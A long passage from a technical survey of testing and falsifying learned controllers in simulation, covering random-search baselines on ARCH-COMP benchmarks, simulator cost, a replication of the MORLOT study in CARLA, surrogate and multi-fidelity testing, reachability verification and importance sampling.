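*Counted from the fixed-format results of Khandait and colleagues.*

For the 15 requirements that random search always broke, the falsification rate can show that a tool is worse than random search, but not that it is better. One gearbox requirement limits the car's speed in the first eight seconds if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute. Random search broke it ten times out of ten, while the tool ARIsTEO broke it four times. Without the random baseline, four out of ten might look like a reasonable result on a hard problem.

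The 120 speed limit is one of the requirements that random search never broke in 15,000 simulations. GLLMPro, which asks a large language model to suggest inputs, broke it with its first suggestion in all ten searches. Anyone who knows what a throttle does can guess that full throttle and no braking will exceed a speed limit, but random search would have to draw several high throttle values and several low brake values at once. GLLMPro's prompts kept the original signal names, so the model's knowledge of cars could help. These public benchmarks may also have been in its training data. The result would probably be different in an environment with unlabelled signals.

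No tool in the competition found an input that violated the steam condenser requirement. One of the tools, Part-X, estimates the share of possible inputs that fail, and its upper limit for the condenser was 0.0027%. If that is right, a random search of 1,500 runs would find a failure at most 4% of the time. However, Part-X's estimates may be unreliable. For a requirement about second gear, it gave an upper limit of zero even though it had found a failure in every search. Random search needed only 74 simulations on average to find one, which suggests a failure rate of about 1.3%.

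Small changes to the rules can move a benchmark from one row of the table to another. One requirement is that a car that shifts into first gear must stay in it for 2.5 seconds. With the fixed input format, random search found a violation every time, after 20.5 simulations on average, which corresponds to a failure rate of about 5% per simulation. With the free format and the same car and budget, it succeeded in only one search out of ten, or about 0.007% per simulation. Sudden jumps in the throttle and brake may provoke quick gear changes that smoother signals do not.

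Tolerances have a similar effect. After each change, the magnet has to settle within a margin of its target, and that margin depends on a constant β. Random search broke the fixed-format requirement in all ten searches with β = 0.03, but in only four with the looser β = 0.04. A designer can use such a constant to set a benchmark's difficulty.

The scores also depend on how much manual preparation each tool received. ATheNA used a separate search goal for each requirement, written by hand after studying how the model worked. For the first-gear requirement, the goal was to bring the first three throttle settings close to 35%, 0% and 50%, with the brake as high as possible, and the search ignored the robustness value. Some of FlexiFal's settings were chosen by trial and error, as the smallest values that still led to a failure. The reported number of simulations does not include this preparation.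 *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) describes a related practice in the research behind FlexiFal: a neural network was enlarged step by step until it did well enough on a fixed set of falsification problems. Tuning of this kind can lead to evaluation overfitting, which testing on new benchmarks can help detect.

New benchmarks are scarce because companies seldom publish their control systems. Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025) therefore added five synthetic environments in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*. A program generates each one by training a model on input and output signals that fit a chosen formula. In the 2026 results, random search never broke three of the environments, broke one in one of ten searches, and broke the last in six of ten. The environments have no physical meaning, so they are useful for comparing search methods but not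 for learning how a real system fails.

### Does filtering by difficulty bias the comparison?

Researchers can avoid wasting simulations by removing the benchmarks on which methods are bound to tie. Peltomäki and Porres did this with the 2023 ARCH-COMP benchmarks. For each requirement, they ran 50 random searches of 75 simulations each, and they dropped the requirement if more than half the searches found a violation. By the detection formula, this removes requirements with a failure rate above about 0.9%. They also dropped the steam condenser and one fuel-control requirement, because at most one tool in the 2023 competition had found violations of them. Ten requirements remained.

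Dropping the easy cases lowers random search's overall success rate. In the 2026 competition, it succeeded in 62% of its searches across the 29 fixed-format requirements, but the rate would be 22% without the 15 requirements that it always broke. A claim that a tool beats random search by a wide margin would then hold only for requirements that are hard for random search, and someone testing a new system doesn't know in advance whether its requirements will be hard.

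Chance adds a smaller bias. If random search truly succeeds 55% of the time on a requirement, it will still score 50% or less in 50 repetitions about 28% of the time, and the requirement will stay in the benchmark. If researchers then reuse those runs as the random baseline, they will underestimate random search's success rate. Running the baseline again after filtering removes this problem.

Filtering benchmarks by random search at least treats all guided methods alike. Filtering them by which tools have succeeded removes the cases where a new method could stand out most and keeps those that suit methods similar to the existing ones. For example, Peltomäki and Porres dropped a fuel-control requirement that two tools could break in all ten searches by 2026, one of them with its first input. Removing the condenser benchmark has not hidden any difference between tools so far, since nobody has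 broken it.

They also excluded the pacemaker, because its requirement depends on the number of paced heartbeats, so robustness can take only a few values and gives a search little guidance. Engineers do write such requirements, and excluding them favors methods that depend on finely graded values. In 2026, random search broke the pacemaker's requirement in six of ten searches, while the tools' results ranged from none to all ten, a separation that few other benchmarks matched.

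Some researchers adjust the requirement instead of dropping the benchmark. In a simplified driving environment called AmbieGen, Peltomäki and Porres required the car to stay within 4.40 units of the road. They chose this threshold to make the task difficult for random search, which found a violation in fewer than 20% of its searches of 300 simulations each. The failure rate for random tests must therefore be below about 0.07%. This is a sensible way to create a hard problem, but random search's poor score then reflects how the threshold was chosen and is not a finding about driving.

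Which benchmarks pass a filter also depends on the set-up. Peltomäki and Porres kept a requirement about the row of five cars, so random search must have broken it in at most half of their 75-simulation searches. In the 2026 competition, random search broke the same requirement after fewer than 20 simulations on average, which would imply a success rate of about 98% in 75. The two groups probably generated their random inputs differently, so a benchmark that passes the filter in one laboratory may be too easy in another. At a budget of 1,500 simulations, several more of the ten are too easy. Random search broke three of the four gearbox requirements on the list every time, though it never broke the 120 speed limit.

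## What complex environments cost

Comparing test methods on one controller in one environment costs about

C = T + M × R × N × t.

T is the time it takes to train the controller, M is the number of methods, R is the number of times the tester repeats each search, N is the number of tests in a search, and t is the time per test, including any time the method spends choosing the test. A tester who uses several environments has to repeat the training and the searches for each one.

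Complexity raises T, because runs tend to have more steps, and t, because the physics, the camera images and the controller's calculations take longer at every step. N should also grow if there are more things to vary or if failures are rarer, and R should grow if results vary more from one search to the next. But a tester with a fixed budget has to reduce M, R or N when t increases. For example, Mazouni and Gotlieb ran fewer repetitions in CARLA than in their other environments because its runs are slow.

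Training a controller in a complex environment can take thousands of times as much processor time as in a simple one. *MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues, 2019) reports training times for DQN, a standard algorithm in which a neural network predicts the long-term reward of each action. A complete training run took 35 seconds on a single laptop core in a toy environment. On Atari games, it took four days of processor time and 64 gigabytes of memory. An experiment with 50 runs took about half an hour in the toy environment but would have taken 200 processor-days on Atari. Part of the difference comes from the length of training, since the toy runs lasted only 20,000 steps and Atari controllers usually need millions.

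### How many failure-free runs are enough

The number of tests depends on the claim. Suppose a tester wants to show that a controller fails in fewer than one run in 10,000. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that n independent random runs all pass at a failure rate of p, to 5% gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. With p = 1/10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. These take five minutes at 10 milliseconds each, but 500 hours at one minute each.

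If a controller passes 30,000 random runs without failing, its failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. This means that a controller with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or more has at most a 5% chance of passing every run. If one run fails, the same bound requires about 47,000 runs in total. The bound holds only for the simulator and the test distribution used, so a controller that passes 30,000 runs in dry weather may still fail often in rain.

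An adversarial search that finds no failures doesn't put an upper bound on the failure rate, however long it runs. Calculating that bound requires independent random tests, but a guided search chooses each test based on earlier ones and may run all its tests in one harmless region. For example, simulated annealing found no failure in 9,000 simulations of Song and colleagues' PPO fuel controller, but another method found one quickly. If the 9,000 simulations had been independent random tests, passing them all would have put the failure rate below about one in 3,000.

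### Covering the space of tests

The 3/p rule does not depend on how many inputs define a test. Thirty thousand random runs give the same bound whether a test consists of two numbers or 400. But the bound only limits how often failures occur. A tester who wants to know where they occur has to cover the space of possible tests, and the cost of doing so grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If a tester tries k values of each of d inputs, the number of combinations is

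N = kᵈ.

Mazouni and Gotlieb mapped Lunar Lander with four million tests, covering every combination of 2,000 values for each of two inputs. At 10 milliseconds per test, this would take about 11 hours. Mapping four inputs at the same resolution would require 2,000⁴ = 1.6 × 10¹³ tests, or about 5,000 years. Their CARLA tests have 406 inputs, so even two values for each would give more than 10¹²² combinations.

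A tester can use a coarser grid, but may then miss small regions of failure. In practice, many of the inputs may hardly matter, and a guided search can succeed in a large space if it finds the few that matter.

### Repeating a study in CARLA

*Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (Ul Haq, Shin and Briand, 2022) tested TransFuser, a neural network that drives in CARLA using camera images and laser scans. TransFuser was the highest-ranked publicly available system on CARLA's leaderboard at the time. The study used the published network, so it required no training, but each simulation took five minutes on average, which limited a four-hour search to about 48 simulations. Even 48 random runs without a failure would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 6%.

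Ul Haq and colleagues said they did not test other driving systems because the experiments took more than 600 hours of computing and because most of the alternatives drove so badly that even a random search would find many violations. The two upper limits in Nodari's argument, the budget and the competence of the available controllers, both applied here, and the study's conclusions rest on one controller.

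MORLOT, a new test method, uses reinforcement learning to control the car's surroundings. At each step it makes one of 17 small changes, such as thickening the fog, turning a pedestrian slightly or giving the car in front a little more throttle. It tries to make TransFuser violate six requirements, including staying in lane, reaching the destination in time and not hitting other vehicles, pedestrians or traffic signs.

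MORLOT caused a collision with another vehicle in 22 of its 30 searches, while random search and two evolutionary methods caused none in a combined 90 searches. Ul Haq and colleagues concluded that only MORLOT could steer the car in front well enough to cause such collisions.

*Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison between MORLOT and random search. It reports that the published code has a setting called "RL", not originally mentioned in the instructions, that determines how the program detects violations. The setting is on by default, which makes the program check whether the distance between two objects has fallen to zero. When it is off, the program uses the simulator's collision and lane sensors instead. The distance check missed most of the collisions that the sensors detected, because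 the calculated distance was small but still above zero.

This did not affect MORLOT because its code set the distance to the threshold whenever a sensor detected a collision. Random search had no such correction, so with the setting on, it could cause a crash that was not counted.

Giamattei and colleagues therefore ran random search both ways, which made three set-ups including MORLOT. They ran each set-up 20 times on each of three routes, for four hours per run and 720 hours in total.

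| Route | MORLOT | Random, sensors used | Random, distances only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 (1.40) | 6.20 (1.50) | 1.70 (0) |
| Left turn | 16.35 (9.60) | 15.35 (9.20) | 5.50 (0) |
| Right turn | 5.45 (0.60) | 5.30 (0.45) | 1.10 (0) |

*Average number of violations per four-hour search, with collisions with the vehicle in front in brackets, from Giamattei and colleagues.*

The handicapped random search reproduced the original result, including the absence of vehicle collisions. Once random search could use the sensors, it violated about as many requirements as MORLOT, with no statistically significant difference on any route. The evolutionary methods in the original study had also caused no vehicle collisions. The same setting may explain their poor scores too, but Giamattei and colleagues did not rerun them.

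### Why MORLOT learned so little

MORLOT learns with Q-learning, which keeps a table of values Q(s, a), the total future reward it expects from taking action a in state s. After each step, which earns a reward r and leads to state s′, it updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here α sets the size of the update, γ is the discount factor, and the maximum is over all actions a′ in the next state. The table helps only if the program returns to states it has visited. MORLOT's state has 19 numbers, such as positions, speeds and rain intensity. Ul Haq and colleagues describe rounding them, but Giamattei and colleagues found that the code joined continuous values into a single label, so two almost identical situations counted as different states. The table grew by nearly one row per step, and MORLOT could seldom use what it had learned.

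A second problem came from having six requirements. MORLOT keeps a table for each requirement and follows the table for whichever unviolated requirement gave the highest reward at the previous step. For most requirements, the reward rises as the relevant distance shrinks. After violating the easy requirements, MORLOT often spent the rest of its time searching for a way to make TransFuser hit a traffic sign or similar object. The car passed close enough to such objects to earn high rewards, but no method in either study caused a collision with one.

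Giamattei and colleagues then replaced the adversary's tables with DQN, whose neural network can treat similar states alike, and gave the adversary only one goal, a collision with the vehicle in front. They compared DQN with Q-learning and random search in another 720 hours of tests. DQN caused about twice as many collisions as either of the others on the straight and right-turn routes, but significantly fewer on the left-turn route. Q-learning was no better than random search on any route, even with a single goal.

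The layout of the routes explains much of this. DQN earned a small reward at every step for bringing the two vehicles closer and a very large one for a collision. On the straight and right-turn routes, it learned to steer the car in front into roadside obstacles, where the back of the car stuck out into TransFuser's lane. On the left-turn route, steering towards TransFuser reduced the distance but rarely led to a crash. Random search did well there because its small changes tended to cancel out, so the car in front went almost straight ahead and hit an obstacle at the start of the bend.

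DQN's success is good evidence that a learning adversary can beat random search in CARLA, but it may not be typical. Giamattei and colleagues chose the requirement and the new design after studying these three routes, and they didn't try any other routes. The left-turn result also shows that a different choice of route could easily have reversed the conclusion.

### Checking results in expensive simulators

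Slow simulation makes it less likely that anyone will find a mistake like the one in the CARLA study, though it did not cause that mistake. Researchers can misconfigure a fast simulator just as easily, and the MDPFuzz code had serious bugs in a fast environment. At five minutes per simulation, 720 hours is enough for about 8,600 simulations. At 10 milliseconds each, they would take less than two minutes, and any sceptical reader could repeat them. Giamattei and colleagues knew of no earlier replication of research that uses reinforcement learning to test driving systems.

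On the left-turn route, random search with working sensors caused about nine collisions with the vehicle in front per four-hour search, but the original study reported none in ten searches. One more search with the sensors on would almost certainly have revealed the discrepancy, and watching recordings of a few near misses might have revealed it even faster. When full replication would take too many resources, it makes sense to check the results that contribute most to the conclusion, especially a baseline of exactly zero.

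### What fast simulators make affordable

Simulators that run on graphics processors have greatly reduced t for some tests by doing the same calculation for thousands of copies of an environment at once. *JaxNaviSim* (2026) describes such a simulator for ship navigation. An older simulator for ordinary processors ran 207 steps per second in one process and 3,153 in 32 processes. The new one reached 3.1 million on a consumer graphics card, the RTX 3090, when it calculated only the ships' movements. When it also calculated the ship's observations and checked for collisions, as a test would require, it ran 530,000 steps per second, about 170 times the older simulator's best.

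| Environment | Speed | Time for 30,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ships, one ordinary process | 207 steps per second | 40 hours |
| Ships, 32 ordinary processes | 3,153 steps per second | 2.6 hours |
| Ships, RTX 3090 | 530,000 steps per second | 57 seconds |
| Ships, H100 (a data-centre processor) | 1.28 million steps per second | 23 seconds |
| Cars in BeamNG | 30–40 seconds per run | 10–14 days |
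| TransFuser in CARLA | 5 minutes per run | 104 days |

*Time needed to bound a failure rate at 1 in 10,000, calculated from the reported speeds. The ship figures assume 1,000 steps per run.*

The ship simulation speeds come from replaying recorded actions, so they leave out the time a neural network would need to choose them. A small network would add little time, but a large one could take longer than the simulation.

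Much of a fast simulator's speed comes from simple physics. *SceneFactory* (2026) reports a peak of 2.3 million steps per second for GPUDrive, a driving simulator that represents a car's motion with a few geometric equations. The SceneFactory simulator models vehicles with a full physics engine and reaches 3,870 steps per second with 32 scenes in parallel. The figures are not strictly comparable, because GPUDrive's includes parked cars and SceneFactory gets faster with more scenes. Even so, the gap suggests that detailed vehicle physics can slow a simulator by a factor of a hundred or more. A tester who wants to know whether a controller brakes too late on a wet road may need that detail.

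Controllers that use cameras are also becoming faster to test. *Isaac Lab* (2025) describes a robot simulator that draws the views of thousands of cameras as tiles of one large image and keeps the data on the graphics processor to avoid slow transfers. Users can trade image quality for speed. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a driving simulator called Gigapixel, which gives up more image quality for speed. Each scene has one light source, and in the experiments all vehicles and fixed objects were blue. Such images can test whether a controller keeps its distance from what it sees, but not whether it can recognise a pedestrian at dusk.

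Random testing benefits more from parallel simulation than most guided searches, because all the random tests can run at the same time. *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive* (2025) describes a simulator that advances a million cars at once on an RTX 3080, at 30 steps per second. Each step covers 0.01 seconds, so a million 60-second runs would take 200 seconds. If all of them passed, the failure rate would be below about three in a million. But each car is simulated at less than a third of real-time speed, and a search that needs the result of one run before proposing the next gains nothing from the other 999,999 cars. Simulating fewer cars would speed up each step, but only up to a point. Evolutionary methods such as CMA-ES fall between random testing and one-at-a-time searches, because they propose tests in batches.

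The simulator's developers acknowledge that they put speed ahead of absolute fidelity. The simulator computes the cars' motion by Euler integration, and Cyranka and colleagues found that switching between two versions of this method could ruin a pendulum controller's score. A bound of three in a million would apply to the simulated cars and might be far too low for real ones.

Some parallel simulators also give different results when a tester repeats the same run. *GPUSimBench* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven parallel simulators. In one experiment, a steel ball rolled down a slope into a stack of 27 cubes, and the researchers recorded the cubes' positions after five seconds. The positions varied between runs, and between parallel copies within a run, even though the starting conditions were identical. The researchers also repeated the experiment 16 times with real objects.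 The simulator ManiSkill came closest, with cubes an average of 2.5 centimetres from the real ones after the researchers had paired simulated and real cubes as favourably as possible.

Such variation has little effect on the 3/p bound, which already assumes that each test's outcome is random. It matters more to a tester who finds one failure in a million runs and wants to reproduce it. Three of the seven simulators also cannot run different kinds of scenes in parallel, so they suit tests that vary speeds and starting positions better than tests that change the objects.

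Testers can now do millions of runs with controllers that read a few numbers and act in simple physics. With camera-based controllers, they can do many runs only if crude images are good enough. Thirty thousand runs of a system like TransFuser in a realistic simulated city would still take one machine more than three months, although a team with 100 machines could finish in about a day.

### How far formal verification scales

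Formal verification can replace sampling with a proof. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) uses reachability analysis, which starts with a set of states, such as every position between 0 and 1 metre combined with every speed between 2 and 3 metres per second. A program calculates a set that is certain to contain every state the system can reach one step later, then repeats this for each further step. If none of these sets includes an unsafe state, the controller cannot fail from any of the starting states within those steps. The sets are usually larger than necessary, so they may include unsafe states even when the controller is safe, which leaves the analysis inconclusive.

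Akinwande and colleagues tested their methods on three standard benchmarks, with three sizes of neural network for each.

| System | State variables | Time steps | Time for forward analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving cart (TORA) | 4 | 20 | 2–3 seconds |
| Simplified car | 4 | 50 | 19–49 minutes |
| Simplified aircraft | 6 | 10 | 97–120 minutes |

*From Akinwande and colleagues. The ranges cover the three sizes of network.*

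The time taken depends on more than the number of state variables. The cart and the car both have four, but the car took at least 500 times as long. The car has more steps and different equations of motion, and the experiment does not separate their effects. Network size mattered less. The largest networks had four times as many neurons as the smallest but took at most 2.3 times as long.

The researchers tried to save time by also working backwards. Their program calculates which states could lead to an unsafe one a few steps later, so the forward analysis only has to show that the system avoids those states. A similar calculation shows whether the system will reach its goal. Compared with forward analysis alone, proving both properties this way was two to four times as fast for the car but took roughly twice as long for the aircraft.

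Six state variables were already too many for BURNS, an older tool that draws sample points to find states that are certain to reach the goal. With up to 50 million samples, it found no usable set of such states for the aircraft, and the computer did not have enough memory for more. In six dimensions, a grid of 50 million points has only about 19 values per variable.

Verifying a network on its own is a different problem. A tester might prove that a cart-pole controller always pushes right when the pole leans right by between 2° and 3°, but a proof about one decision does not show that the pole stays up over 500 steps. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a yearly contest that compares the scalability and speed of tools for verifying networks. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists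 scalability among the current challenges for verifying neural networks.

The benchmark controllers that Akinwande and colleagues verified take four or six numbers as input. Verifying TransFuser the same way would require equations for how its camera images and laser scans change as the car moves through the city, and a program that could compute the network's possible outputs for whole sets of images. A tester who needs a proof of safety today has to choose an environment with few state variables, known equations and a limited number of steps. Akinwande and colleagues note that industry widely uses sampling instead because it scales, though it cannot give a formal guarantee.

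## Ways to test in complex environments at lower cost

Testers can reduce the computation needed to test in a complex environment without simplifying the environment. They can, for example, predict a test's outcome before simulating it, do part of the search in a faster simulator, sample dangerous situations more often than they occur in reality, or train an adversary once and reuse it. These methods all rely on assumptions in place of some simulations.

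### Predicting failures before simulating them

A surrogate model is a learned predictor of a test's outcome that takes little compute to run. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) presents Indago, a tool that trains a surrogate on records from the controller's own training. During that training, the controller encounters thousands of randomly drawn configurations, such as different arrangements of parked cars, and fails in some of them.

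1. Record the configuration of every training run and whether the controller failed. Discard the earliest runs, in which it failed mainly because it had not learned anything yet.
2. Train a small neural network to predict failure from the configuration. Because failures are rare, each run gets the weight N/(2m), where N is the number of runs and m is the number with the same outcome. With 200 failures in 6,000 runs, each failure counts 15 times and each pass about half a time.
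3. Start from a configuration that failed during training. Calculate which parameter has the most influence on the predicted chance of failure, and change it in the direction that raises the prediction. Repeat this for 5 to 30 seconds.
4. Simulate the finished controller in the configuration with the highest prediction.

Biagiola and Tonella tried this on three learned controllers. In Parking, a car must reach a given space without hitting parked cars. In Humanoid, a two-legged robot must stay on its feet for 300 steps, and the test sets the 47 numbers that describe its initial pose and motion. In Driving, a car steers by camera along a track whose curves the test sets. Their comparison included sampling, a method by Uesato and colleagues that draws many random configurations and simulates the one that the same predictor rates most dangerous.

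| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sampling | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Indago, hill climbing | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Indago, genetic algorithm | 27 | 4 | 42 |

*Average number of failures in 100 tests, from Biagiola and Tonella.*

The genetic algorithm, which combines parts of several configurations as well as changing them, found the most failures, but in Driving the car behaved in much the same way in most of them. Biagiola and Tonella prefer hill climbing because the failures it found were more varied and, by their count, 50% more numerous than those found by sampling. When they trained the controllers further on the failing configurations, the controllers learned to handle them, so the tasks were not impossible.

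These gains are per simulation and exclude search time. In Humanoid, the genetic algorithm found roughly four times as many failures as random testing but spent five seconds on each search. It therefore saves time only if simulating a configuration takes longer than about 1.7 seconds.

The predictors were poor. On held-out training runs, only 25% of the failures predicted in Driving were real, and the predictor recognised only 12% of the real ones. The figures were 24% and 17% in Parking, and 62% and 48% in Humanoid. Missing a failure is more serious than raising a false alarm, which wastes one simulation, because the search moves away from that configuration without simulating it. Biagiola and Tonella accepted missed failures when they chose predictors mainly for having few false alarms.

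The method also assumes that the finished controller fails in situations similar to those where its earlier versions failed. This assumption held well in Parking, where replaying configurations that had failed in training, without any search, exposed 31 failures, more than either version of Indago did. In Humanoid, replay exposed only one failure.

To test the methods when old failures are a poor guide to new ones, the researchers trained new controllers in easier versions of the environments. Replay exposed one failure in Parking, one in Humanoid and two in Driving, while hill climbing from random starting points found three in each. When the surrogate predicted how close a run came to failing, such as how low the robot's body sank, instead of whether it failed, hill climbing found 12 failures in Humanoid and 10 in Driving, but still only three in Parking. In Parking, the researchers had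 measured danger by the length of the run, and a run can be long simply because the car starts far from its space.

### Searching in a cheap simulator first

A tester can search for failures in a fast simulator, which may use longer time steps, simpler physics or perfect sensors, and then check the results in a slower, more accurate one. Some failures will not recur in the accurate simulator because they came from a flaw in the fast one. The search will also miss failures whose causes are absent from the fast simulator, and the confirmation step cannot reveal them.

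A failure found in a simpler simulator may also need small changes before it occurs in a high-fidelity one. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) presents a method for finding these changes. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary to cause the most likely failure. At each step before a failure, the adversary receives a reward of log P(a | s), the logarithm of the probability of its disturbance a in state s. It receives an infinite penalty if the run ends without a failure. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the failure with the highest total reward is the most probable one.

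The method then transfers a failure to the more compute-intensive simulator using the backward algorithm, which Salimans and Chen invented for learning a hard video game from one demonstration.

1. Train the adversary in the cheap simulator until it causes a failure.
2. Replay its disturbances in the expensive simulator and record the states along the way.
3. Start new runs near the end of this recording, where only a few steps remain, and train the adversary until it causes a failure from there.
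4. Move the starting point back a few steps and train again. Continue until the adversary can cause a failure from the beginning.
5. If five starting points in a row produce no failure within the training limit, reject the original failure as spurious.

Training the adversary from near the end of a recorded failure needs only short runs, and it often exposes a spurious failure before the tester has put much work into it. Because the adversary varies its actions during training, it can also find a real failure close to the recorded one.

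In the experiments, a car approached a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour while the adversary controlled the pedestrian and the sensor noise. The car followed a fixed formula, so the experiments tested the search method, not a learned controller.

| What the cheap simulator simplified | Cheap steps | Expensive steps, new adversary | Expensive steps, adversary from cheap simulator | Expensive simulator only |
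|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps (0.5 instead of 0.1 seconds) | 25,600 | 19,760 | 15,230 | 44,800 |
| Numbers rounded to one decimal place | 57,200 | 13,320 | 2,840 | 46,800 |
| No filtering of noisy measurements | 112,000 | 18,600 | 2,750 | 44,800 |
| Simplified perception | 100,000 | 6,330 | – | 135,000 |

*Simulation steps needed to find a failure, from Koren and colleagues.*

The method cut the number of steps in the high-fidelity simulator by 56% to 95%, even when the backward algorithm trained a new adversary. Continuing with the adversary from the low-fidelity simulator usually saved more steps, but in some cases that adversary found no failure where a new one did.

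With the filter missing, the method used 112,000 steps in the faster simulator to save about 42,000 in the slower one, so it saves time only if a step in the faster simulator takes less than 38% as long. If the faster simulator were only twice as fast, the whole procedure would take longer than searching in the slower one directly. The table also contains only one result for each method, although these searches depend on chance.

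Koren and colleagues also used the method in DriveSim, a detailed simulator from the chip company Nvidia. It found a failure in 4,060 steps, which took 10 hours. At that speed, 44,800 steps would take about four and a half days. They did not run a direct search in DriveSim, so the actual time saved is unknown.

They acknowledge that some failures in a compute-heavy simulator may have no close counterpart in a lighter one, and that starting from a known failure could make those failures harder to find. They hope that most failures in the compute-heavy simulator also exist in the lighter one.

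### Choosing a simulator for each test

That hope proved badly wrong in some of the newer experiments in *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026). *SimFusion* tested two driving systems, each in a simulator that needs little compute and in one that needs much more. Autoware Mini had to brake for a pedestrian in one scenario and respond to a car cutting in in another. FrenetiX, which plans by generating and comparing possible paths, had to change lanes on a motorway.

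In the cut-in scenario, six searches in the faster simulator ran 3,675 tests and found no failures that recurred in the slower one. Six equally long searches in the slower simulator ran 1,920 tests and found 772 failures. A tester who searched only in the faster simulator and then checked the results in the slower one would have concluded that the system was safe.

SimFusion, the researchers' method, therefore predicts where the two simulators will disagree.

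1. Run a sample of tests in both simulators and record whether they agree on each outcome.
2. Train a classifier to estimate the probability of agreement from the test's parameters.
3. During the search, run a new test in the cheap simulator if this estimate is above 0.8, and in the expensive one otherwise.
4. Use the results from both simulators to propose new tests, and go back to step 3 until the time runs out.
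5. Rerun any failures found in the cheap simulator in the expensive one.

The classifier only has to predict whether a more detailed simulation would change the verdict, which the researchers expected to be easier than predicting the outcome itself. They compared the classifier with a surrogate model that replaces the compute-heavy simulator whenever the surrogate's prediction seems reliable enough.

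| Search | Emergency braking (3 hours) | Cut-in (2.5 hours) | Lane change (6 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap simulator only | 17 | 0 | 6 |
| Expensive simulator only | 76 | 129 | 16 |
| Surrogate model | 164 | 88 | 37 |
| SimFusion | 247 | 177 | 44 |

*Average number of confirmed failures per search over six searches, from Sorokin and colleagues. The times exclude the final confirmation.*

On average, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as a search using only the compute-intensive simulator and 1.6 times as many as a search using only the surrogate. It ran 31% fewer compute-intensive simulations than the search that used only that simulator.

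The learned classifier seems to account for only part of the improvement that Sorokin and colleagues credit to it. In their control experiment, they chose the simulator for each test at random, and SimFusion found 22% more lane-change failures than random choice did. Random choice must therefore have found about 36 failures, more than twice as many as the compute-intensive simulator alone. Much of the gain seems to come from using both simulators in one search, however the tester divides the tests between them.

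The classifier also needs training data, which took 7.4 hours to collect for Autoware Mini. Spread over six braking searches, this raises the average time per failure from 44 to 62 seconds. If a tester ran only one search, the average would be 152 seconds, compared with 142 in the slower simulator alone. Collecting the data makes sense for a team that tests the same system repeatedly, as long as changes to the system don't make the classifier obsolete.

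SimFusion misses a failure when its classifier wrongly predicts that the two simulators will agree and the test passes in the faster one. The researchers took a sample of tests that had passed in the faster simulator alone and reran them in the slower one, where 20% failed in the braking scenario and 16% in the lane change. In an average braking search, about 169 tests ran only in the faster simulator. If the sample was typical, up to 34 of them were missed failures, compared with the 247 failures that the search found.

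Sorokin and colleagues write that the simulators that need less compute missed real failures much more often than they reported false ones, but percentages elsewhere in the paper imply the opposite, so it is unclear which error is more common. Either way, no more than about a quarter of the failures in one simulator also occurred in the other. The two gave the same result on most tests, but mainly because most tests passed in both.

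### Drawing dangerous situations more often

None of these searches measures how often a controller fails. Importance sampling estimates the failure rate by drawing dangerous situations more often than they naturally occur, then weighting each result to correct for the difference.

Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in ordinary use and q(x) the probability with which the tester draws it. Let f(x) be 1 if the controller fails in x and 0 if it passes. After n tests, x₁ to xₙ, the estimated failure rate is

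F = (1/n) Σᵢ f(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

The average of each term is Σₓ q(x) · f(x) · p(x)/q(x). The q(x) cancels, which leaves Σₓ f(x)p(x), the true failure rate. This works only if q(x) is above zero for every situation in which the controller could fail.

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road in one run out of 1,000, and the controller hits 10% of these pedestrians and never fails otherwise. Its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. In 1,000 ordinary runs, the expected number of failures is 0.1, so a tester would probably see none. If the tester makes a pedestrian step out in half the runs, about 50 of the 1,000 runs will fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0001, which matches the true rate. The standard error is about 14% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need roughly 526,000 runs to be equally precise.

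The estimate can be badly wrong if the tester overlooks a danger. Suppose that a tyre also bursts in one run out of 10,000 and always causes a crash, which doubles the true failure rate to 2 in 10,000. If the tester samples burst tyres only once in a million runs, 1,000 runs will almost certainly include none. The estimate will then stay near 1 in 10,000, with a small standard error that makes it look reliable. If a burst tyre does occur, that run has a weight of 0.0001/0.000001 = 100 and raises the estimate to about 10%, 500 times the true rate. Drawing a tenth of all runs from ordinary conditions keeps every weight at or below 10, but a tester with 1,000 runs would still probably miss the burst tyre.

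Long runs cause a similar problem. The weight of a run is the product of the ratios at all its steps, so changing the probabilities at hundreds of steps can leave a few runs with nearly all the weight. Changing them only at the steps that most affect the outcome is safer, but the tester has to know which steps those are.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) train the surrounding vehicles to create danger at critical moments. Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with this because almost nothing dangerous happens in most of the data. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's vehicle-testing centre, the method first removes the long periods in which other drivers and pedestrians behave as expected, and keeps the moments that demand a reaction, such as another driver running a red light. The surrounding vehicles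 learn from what remains, and the system under test then drives among them. The aim is to get the same safety estimate as in ordinary traffic with far fewer tests.

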